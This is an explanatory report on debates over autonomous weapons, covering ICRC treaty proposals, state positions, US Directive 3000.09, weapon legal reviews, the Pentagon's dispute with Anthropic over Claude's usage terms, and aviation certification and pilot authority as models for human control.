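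The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them, but afterwards it goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A weapon released while the soldiers were aboard might find the bus when it is carrying civilians, with the same shape and engine heat.

Better sensors would not solve this problem. In another of the ICRC's examples, enemy soldiers drive utility trucks of the kind that fleeing civilians also use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 100 such trucks, 10 driven by soldiers and 90 by civilians. If a weapon recognises the model perfectly and is equally likely to strike any of the trucks, a given strike has a 90% chance of hitting civilians. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, and the weapon's target profile doesn't include that information.

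The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets, missiles and military radars. The status of these objects is unlikely to change between the time the user switches the weapon on and the time it strikes, and they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For example, a weapon set to recognise the sonar signature of a type of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

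The restriction would rule out some militarily useful attacks. For example, an army could not use autonomous weapons against an enemy travelling in pickup trucks, even in a desert where it knew there were no other vehicles. The separate limit to places without civilians would already remove most of the danger there, but the restriction would also protect civilians if a commander were wrong about how empty the desert was.

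### Weighing harm in advance

A radar is military by nature, but a strike on it can still be unlawful. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told the news agency AFP that a radar-seeking munition might hit a radar located on infrastructure that civilians also use (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). Even if the weapon identified its target correctly, the strike might do disproportionate harm.

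A proportionality judgement weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on which object the weapon strikes and when. According to the ICRC's legal paper, an army that sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of an attack on one air-defence system may weigh each strike in the light of the attack as a whole. If the weapon roams and strikes unconnected targets, the user must justify each strike separately. In a city, the user must also count foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing water after a strike damages a power line.

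The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require an attacker to use a slower weapon, if one would work, instead of one that acts too fast for anyone to call off a strike.

The proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether is stricter than current law, which tolerates civilian harm that is not excessive. The ICRC acknowledges that some of its rules go beyond existing law. Critics can object that such a rule might sometimes increase the harm to civilians. An army barred from using a small autonomous munition against a tank beside a house might use a large guided bomb and destroy the house as well. In many cases it could instead use a small munition with an operator choosing the target, and the treaty would then cause civilians no extra harm. The objection is stronger where the enemy jams the radio link that the operator needs.

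### The dignity argument

The moral objection to machines that target people does not depend on how often they make mistakes. Gisel told AFP that these weapons reduce human beings to data and that a machine process ultimately decides who lives and who dies. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of an ICRC meeting, humanitarian organisations fear the loss of human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility. The meeting linked these concerns to the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that appeals to the principle of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

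One argument for a treaty is that killing an enemy in war, even when justified, is so grave that someone should decide to kill that particular person and be able to refrain. A sniper who sees that the man in his sights is crying can hold his fire, even though the law would let him shoot. A weapon that selects targets by outline and heat can't make that choice, because it detects only whether the man matches its target profile. On this view, using such a weapon would wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never struck a civilian.

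A soldier's dignity probably does not depend on who or what fires the weapon. A bomber crew that destroys a barracks at night does not consider each sleeping soldier individually, and few people think this makes the attack unlawful. On a panel at an ICRC conference, Conroy (2024) called the idea of giving machines life-or-death decisions "utterly horrifying", but immediately turned to the nature of war itself.

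Gisel attributes the final decision to a machine process, but according to the ICRC's own legal analysis, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both can be true if a person decides to attack and the machine determines who dies. The dignity argument then depends on the claim that each victim is owed an individual decision, and the men in the barracks did not get one either.

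Its defenders can answer that the bomber crew at least chose those men as a group, while the person who releases a searching weapon has chosen nobody in particular. That makes the weapon more like an anti-personnel mine than a bomber. This answer is reasonable, but it applies much more clearly to a weapon that searches a whole valley than to one sent against a single trench.

Crewed vehicles are a harder case for the argument from dignity. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could destroy an armoured personnel carrier with ten soldiers inside but could not shoot a soldier walking beside it. In both cases, soldiers would die because a sensor had matched a profile, so if the matching is what offends against dignity, the legal strike is worse because it kills more people. The distinction makes more sense as a legal rule, because the shape of a personnel carrier is good evidence of a military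 objective and a human shape is not. Existing treaties similarly prohibit anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

An army could comply with a ban on targeting people and still attack them by setting its weapons to target motorcycles, which rarely move without a rider. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would close that gap. Without that restriction, the ban would protect people on foot much better than people using vehicles.

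### Proliferation, speed and escalation

The security argument for a treaty concerns risks to people far from any particular attack. The ICRC warns in its working paper that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons built to target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them too. Police forces might also adopt them. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a match to a target profile cannot show that either condition is met.

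A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would shrink the supply available to armed groups. Armies buy weapons in quantity, and armed groups can capture or buy what armies own. The ban might do little about home-made weapons, since a treaty would not bind a criminal gang and a competent amateur might attach recognition software to a commercial drone.

Guterres and Spoljaric also warn against weapons that make war easier to wage. A government may be more willing to attack if it can send machines instead of soldiers, although remotely piloted drones already let it do this to a large extent. Autonomy also speeds up fighting, and the ICRC's legal paper mentions unforeseen interactions between an autonomous weapon and other systems, including the enemy's. For example, two warships could be shadowing each other in a crisis, both with their guns in automatic mode. If one gun mistook a drone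 for a missile and fired, the other ship's system could respond, and the exchange would be under way before either captain knew how it began.

The ban on targeting people would not prevent escalation, because autonomous weapons could still target warships and missiles, which are military by nature. Preventing it would depend on human supervision and on limits on where the weapons operate. Supervision adds little when escalation happens so quickly, and the proposal requires it only as far as feasible. The fear of proliferation is therefore a much stronger argument for the ban than the fear of escalation.

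Supporters also want rules in place before armies come to depend on the weapons. The ICRC says that current autonomous weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, almost always under supervision, so its restrictions would take little away from most armed forces. This argument will weaken as practice changes. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and activists told the Associated Press of isolated strikes by independent drones, though not of widespread use. The ICRC observes that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and they may feel the same about autonomous weapons. A paper that Brazil presented in November 2025 is encouraging for the campaign because, according to Stop Killer Robots, its backers include states that have declared a military interest in these weapons.

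## The case for existing law and national judgement

The governments that resist a treaty argue that IHL already covers autonomous weapons, as it does every weapon, and that each state should decide how to apply it to its own forces. The United States, Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye all hold versions of this position. China would accept a ban, but only on a category so narrow that it would include few weapons, if any.

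### Why existing law might be enough

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that international humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including those of the future. A commander who sends a swarm of drones into a crowded market therefore breaks the same rule as one who shells it. Opponents of a treaty add that law-abiding armies already have to limit such weapons, and that a government that breaks existing law would probably ignore a new treaty too. This argument does not address the International Committee of the Red Cross's point that law-abiding states interpret the existing rules in different ways.

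Opponents also argue that the right form of human control depends on the mission. A treaty that required an operator to approve every shot would make a ship's automatic defensive gun useless. A treaty that required someone to be able to call off every attack would rule out underwater drones that hunt submarines, because the drones cannot keep a radio link in deep water, though they meet very few civilians there. Neither rule would protect many civilians in these cases. Boulanin and colleagues accept similar trade-offs, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a treaty or each military should make them.

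The humanitarian argument against early rules is that they could forbid weapons that would spare civilians. An American paper for the 2018 Geneva talks gave examples such as munitions that disable themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians. Experts disagree about whether machines will fight more lawfully than soldiers, but a state that bans a technology early may never find out.

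The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that a treaty can exempt better weapons from a ban. It bans most weapons that scatter small bomblets, but exempts those with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Some sensor-fused artillery shells qualify. The negotiators could write such a precise exception because the shells already existed, and nobody can do the same for software that doesn't exist yet. The humanitarian argument is therefore strong against a ban on machine learning as a method, but much weaker against limits on area and running time, which an army could observe however good its sensors became.

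Rivalry gives governments another reason to resist new limits on autonomous weapons. Some American military leaders have said the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### How the governments differ

In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on the first resolution about autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and Israel, Türkiye and China abstained.

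**The United States** prefers detailed national policy and voluntary international promises. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 countries had endorsed by November 2024. Their commitments include carrying out legal reviews, training personnel and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia, China and India have not endorsed the declaration, and it has no means of enforcement. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further towards autonomy. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

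Russia objects to any international standard for human control. Its delegates have called "meaningful human control" politicised and argued that each state should choose its own forms of control. In September 2026, Russian and American diplomats together had several safeguards removed from the Geneva text, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by IANS, an Indian news agency.

**Israel** argues that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, when they design, test and review it and when they decide to launch it. This resembles Ekelhof's account of control spread over many people, and it means a weapon may not need supervision in flight. Israel has published nothing comparable to the American directive, so outsiders can't check how it applies the principle.

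India considers a binding treaty premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where the main military powers take part. It also worries that new rules could widen the technology gap between countries. An Indian diplomat chaired the expert group in its first two years.

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, has argued that states should agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they discuss a general ban. That definition would determine which Turkish products a ban affected.

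**China** distinguishes between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons in its papers for the Geneva talks. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to qualify. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate ones. China could therefore support a ban on this category while giving up almost nothing, much as Britain could have done with its 2017 definition.

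### How Directive 3000.09 works

The American directive is the most useful example of national judgement because its text is public. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original version in 2012 (Scharre, 2023). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires each weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

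In a 2018 paper, the American government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person need not operate it by hand. One limit in the directive resembles the ICRC's proposals. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request more input from the operator. But the commander chooses both, and the directive sets no maximum.

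An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions must pass a senior review twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
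| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, including against enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Besides supervised guns that defend crewed ships and occupied bases, the exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, including "fire and forget" missiles whose users rely on tactics to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, so officials must document why it applies, and commanders need approval to use the weapon in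 other ways. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

A weapon that receives an exemption or waiver must still be tested. Testers must check how it behaves in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. If engineers later change the software, testers must confirm that the safety features still work. The directive sets no pass mark. It defines reducing failures as lowering unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

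Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was meant to let project managers go ahead, because they now had a clear procedure to follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but considered it inadequate to the risks. Both assessments are plausible, since a clear procedure can make a weapon both safer and easier to approve.

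It is uncertain how closely officials follow such policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. But four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten positions. The survey was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that is less binding than the directive. Still, the findings suggest that a detailed policy can exist without enough people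 to apply it.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and, because AI changes so quickly, to review it every year. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed", which a person on the loop could do. It does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the department has no explicit order to keep or drop that standard.

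A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and cause friendly fire. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the host government would close the bases or forbid overflights.

The deadline passed on 3 September. IANS reported that the department had not released a new version by late September, and none appears to have become public by early December. The effect of any revision on the human-judgment standard, the exemptions and the testing duties is therefore unknown. By law, the department must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons.

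The forces that will use these weapons are expanding. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans for a new command for uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". A government that relies on national policy can correct bad rules or loosen good ones within months.

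### How a weapon review works

Every version of the case for existing law relies on states' own legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties, but the United States has reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

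The state that wants the weapon carries out the review, usually through military or defence ministry lawyers advised by engineers and sometimes doctors. If they were reviewing a munition that finds and attacks air-defence radars, they would first learn how it works, how the army plans to use it and what the tests showed. Then they would check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers. If none does, they would ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as keeping it away from civilian airports whose radars it might mistake for military ones.

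Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need evidence of what targets it will select in places where nobody has tested it, whereas with a rifle they can leave distinction to the soldier who will aim it. They also cannot settle proportionality in advance, because it depends on each attack. A review can therefore show that a weapon has lawful uses, but commanders must still decide whether a particular use is lawful.

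Critics note that few states carry out regular weapons reviews. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but researchers have identified only about twenty states with established procedures. States also rarely publish the results, and no international body checks them. The American senior review is similarly opaque. A 2019 congressional research report found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. According to Human Rights Watch, an official declined in January 2023 to tell campaigners whether any had. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which may help legislators more than the public.

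Updates create a further difficulty, because a review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it. Under the American directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. Someone must decide whether each update makes a substantial difference, and a series of updates too small to require a new review could together change the weapon substantially.

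Reviewers may also have little time. A memo Hegseth signed in September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a jammer similar to one already in service, but it is very short for a gun with new target-recognition software.

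### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also try to limit how armies use their products. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

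Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Amodei said he objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough for them, but he left open that such weapons might be needed later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

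Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation because the relevant law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a company openly enforcing its contract does not fit that description. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

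On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon said the ruling completely validated its position. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

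The majority's concern is reasonable where a restriction is built into the model, because a commander needs to know that a system won't refuse a task during an operation. But Anthropic had told the department about its restrictions, so the department could have planned around them or bought another model. The restriction on autonomous weapons may also have had little practical effect on the department at the time. A Pentagon official said in June, in a statement quoted by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The larger disagreement was over who should decide on future uses. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's own policy.

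An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, but the company may know more about how its model fails. Neither ruling obliges Anthropic to sell Claude without restrictions, so a supplier can still refuse a contract, though it may lose other military business. The June memorandum weakens suppliers' position further. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets this as an effort to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute. If a supplier found after delivery that its model was misidentifying targets, it could warn the military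 but could not switch the system off without the government's approval.

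## How aviation certifies automation and keeps a pilot in command

Directive 3000.09 leaves it to American officials to decide how often a weapon may fail. Civil aviation authorities publish the failure rates they will accept, and a manufacturer must show that an aircraft's design meets them before airlines may carry passengers in it. One pilot has final authority over each flight. After an accident, investigators look for the causes and publish what they find.

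### From hazard to failure rate

Type certification is an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply and what evidence will show compliance, and the manufacturer then does the analyses and tests. If a feature is too unusual for the existing rules, the FAA can write a special condition for that design, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rules for airliners. A manufacturer that also wants European approval must meet EASA's rules as well as the FAA's, even where they differ. Both authorities rely heavily on the manufacturer's own engineers, some of whom the FAA authorises to check compliance on its behalf.

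Automatic landing shows how regulators certify an automated function. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted method, though a manufacturer may propose another.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the system does, then work out what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing in each phase of flight. They do this early, while they can still change the design. If the system disconnects with a warning at 300 metres on a clear day, the pilots can land by hand, but if it pushes the nose down at 20 metres in fog, it may kill everyone on board.

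Next, the engineers put each failure condition into a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur. The last column of the table shows the usual development assurance level, a grade for how rigorously engineers must develop the software and electronics.

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
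| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken film screen | None | E |

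A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. Flight tests can't demonstrate the required rate of about one failure per billion flight hours, because one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to complete that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures can combine.

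The FAA's guidance limits how engineers can show that a system is safe. Automatic landing matters only in the last minutes of a flight, so they may not average its risk over a ten-hour journey. If they want approval for landing in fog, they usually can't use the rarity of fog to support their case. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the permitted risk equally among them:

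10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

They chose this shortcut because adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical. The shortcut makes the limit less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to cause 0.09 accidents, but 100 such conditions would be expected to cause nine. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and it won't accept a calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen. It keeps the limit because aircraft that meet it and the other design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

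### Two channels that fail together

Designers reach such low rates by using more than one channel, a set of sensors and computers that can do the job alone. Suppose an automatic landing system has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

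This is one in 10 billion, ten times better than the target.

Now suppose that 1% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps because they share a power supply. The rate of these common-cause failures is:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The system now misses the target by a factor of 100. The FAA may tolerate a miss by a factor of three, since data on parts are imprecise, but not one this large. Adding a third identical channel would not help if the same fault disabled it too. The designers would have to reduce the share of failures that disable both channels from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

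In practice, the design would be rejected before anyone calculated its probability of failure. The FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, and it counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers therefore search for anything the channels share, such as a sensor, a power source, a compartment where fluid could leak, or a mistake in the specification. Separating the wiring protects against a local fire but not against an error in a program that both channels run. Some manufacturers have different teams write different programs for different processors, but both teams may still misread the same ambiguous requirement.

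The calculation also assumes that both channels are working at the start of the hour. Suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 100 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has already failed is about 100 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻³. The chance of losing the other channel in the next hour is 10⁻⁵, so the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The mechanics would have to check the backup every ten hours to bring that down to 10⁻⁹.

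Until 2024, American rules let the FAA certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA now requires manufacturers to first eliminate hidden failures where practical, for example by adding monitors that alert the crew, and then limit how long any others can last.

### Development assurance for software

A failure rate per hour makes sense for a pump, which wears out, but software fails because of mistakes in the program, which recur whenever the same conditions arise. Testing every possible condition is usually impossible, since a program with only 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations.

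Authorities therefore judge software mainly by how its engineers developed it. The industry has written standards for this, which the FAA accepts as one way to comply:

- **ARP4754** covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how engineers set requirements and assign levels from A to E.
- **ARP4761** describes methods of safety assessment. In a fault tree, for instance, engineers start from a crash and work back through every combination of failures that could cause it.
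- **DO-178C** covers software, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. (A companion standard, DO-254, covers electronic hardware.)

Suppose the landing program must raise the nose when the radio altimeter reads below 15 metres and landing mode is active. Under DO-178C, engineers record this as a requirement, link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that isn't linked to a requirement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result on its own. One test varies the altitude while landing mode stays active, and another varies the mode while the altitude stays below 15 metres. For many of the checks, someone other than the author must verify the work.

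This process gives good evidence that software meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. Engineers following ARP4754 also check the requirements, but they have to imagine the situations the aircraft will meet. If they underestimate how dangerous a function could be, they will give it too low an assurance level, and it will receive less scrutiny.

### What pilots must be able to understand and do

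The safety analysis often relies on pilots to respond correctly to faults. If a fault is catastrophic unless the crew disconnects the autopilot, someone has to judge whether the crew will do so. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Analysts may assume that pilots will respond correctly if they will recognise the warning and the necessary actions will not overload them. Specialists and pilots review these assumptions, and may need to test them in a simulator when the situation is complex. A calculated rate of one in a billion can therefore depend on a human response whose reliability nobody has calculated. In the 737 MAX crashes, an assumption about how pilots would respond proved wrong.

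Rule 25.1302, which the European Union adopted in 2007 and the United States in 2013, is aviation's nearest equivalent to a requirement for meaningful human control. It is meant to reduce errors caused by cockpit design and to let pilots detect and manage those that remain, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. The American text, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR) as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the equipment. Crews must have the controls and information they need, in a clear form. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must allow the crew to intervene in a way that suits the task.

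According to EASA's guidance to the European version, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a qualified crew should be able to know what a system is doing and why. Pilots do not need to know all its internal logic, but displays should also show what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. On early Airbus A320s, entering "33" could command a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet a minute, depending on the mode selected. Investigators considered a mix-up of this kind one likely explanation for a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that killed 87 people.

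The rule also assumes that trained crews will make mistakes. Designers can help pilots notice and reverse an error, make its effects obvious and survivable, or prevent it, for example with a guard over a switch. EASA says authorities sometimes accepted error-prone designs because they expected training to compensate, and that this is often inappropriate. It also warns manufacturers against concluding too much from a trial in which no pilot makes an error, because the scenario may have been too easy.

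Article 36 proposed that governments require much the same information and power to act for people who use weapons. Its proposal was not binding, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the certification authority on both points to get a design approved.

### The pilot in command

Many people contribute to a flight, including mechanics, controllers and the airline's dispatchers, but Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. The annex, which contains ICAO's rules of the air, also makes that pilot responsible for following those rules, whether or not he or she is handling the controls. The pilot may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

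National law makes this binding. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, though the FAA can ask for a written explanation afterwards.

In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner that had just left New York's LaGuardia airport. Controllers offered runways at two airports, which the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, could refuse without anyone's permission. He judged that he could reach neither airport and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

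This differs from Israel's view that control can be spread over everyone who designs, tests and launches a weapon. Aviation spreads the work just as widely, but someone on the flight can still overrule the plan. The pilot's responsibility has limits. A captain answers for the decision to take off in a storm, but cannot inspect the autopilot's code and must rely on the manufacturer and the aviation authority to check it.

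### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

A pilot's final legal authority does not determine whether a computer may refuse the pilot's command. Regulators have certified both Airbus's fixed flight limits and Boeing's limits, which a pilot can override.

A fixed limit is useful when a pilot has no time to fly precisely. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back as hard as possible without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. The limit also protects a frightened pilot who pulls back for the wrong reason.

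The argument for letting pilots override the limit is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot diving towards the ground might reasonably choose to bend the wings to avoid hitting it. Sensors can also fail, and if they wrongly indicate an imminent stall, a fixed limit may push the nose down while the pilot is correctly trying to raise it. Airbus reduces this danger by comparing several sensors and removing some protections when the computers detect a serious disagreement. The pilots then have more authority, but they lose those protections just when they have to work out what has gone wrong.

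EASA warns against adding too many protections, because they could stop pilots from using their judgement in situations the manufacturer did not predict. If protections become a nuisance, crews may also find ways around them. But EASA's guidance on predictable behaviour and intervention under 25.1302 excludes systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as fly-by-wire controls. Other rules cover those systems, so 25.1302 is little help in choosing between the Airbus and Boeing approaches.

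### Three categories of civil drone

Unlike the pilot in command of an airliner, a drone's pilot is not aboard and so does not share the risks of the flight. The European Union regulates civil drones according to the danger a flight poses to others.

| Category | Typical flight | Approval | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within sight, below 120 metres and not over a crowd | None before the flight | Watches the drone and must be able to take control |
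| Specific | Inspecting a power line beyond the pilot's sight | The authority approves the operator's risk assessment, or the operator declares that it will follow a standard scenario | One for each flight, unless the operation is autonomous |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over a crowd | The authority certifies the drone and the operator | Licensed, where the operation has one |

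In the specific category, the operator assesses who could be hurt on the ground and which aircraft the drone might meet. The operator can reduce the risk, for instance by choosing an empty route or fitting a parachute. The greater the remaining risk, the more evidence the authority requires. An operator inspecting a remote pipeline therefore does not need to prove the same reliability as an airliner's manufacturer.

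European drone law calls an operation autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. This is narrower than the Pentagon's definition, which also counts weapons that an operator can override. The open category excludes autonomous operations but allows automatic ones, such as following a programmed route while the pilot watches. In the specific category, an operator may run an autonomous flight without naming a remote pilot, but must properly assign the tasks and responsibilities a remote pilot would have. If a drone flies from a docking box at a power station every night, someone must still be responsible for checking the weather and airspace. These rules do not cover military drones.

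### Investigating without assigning blame

Annex 13 to the same convention governs the investigation of accidents and serious incidents. The country where an accident happened normally leads the investigation. Countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, may send representatives, so investigators who know the design can take part. The lead country issues a preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish the final one within a year.

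The sole purpose of an accident investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. Pilots are more likely to admit misreading a display if the admission won't become evidence against them, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to change the display. Courts can still hear cases separately. The Dutch Safety Board's Annex 13 investigation identified the type of missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, while a separate criminal investigation led a Dutch court to convict three men in their absence.

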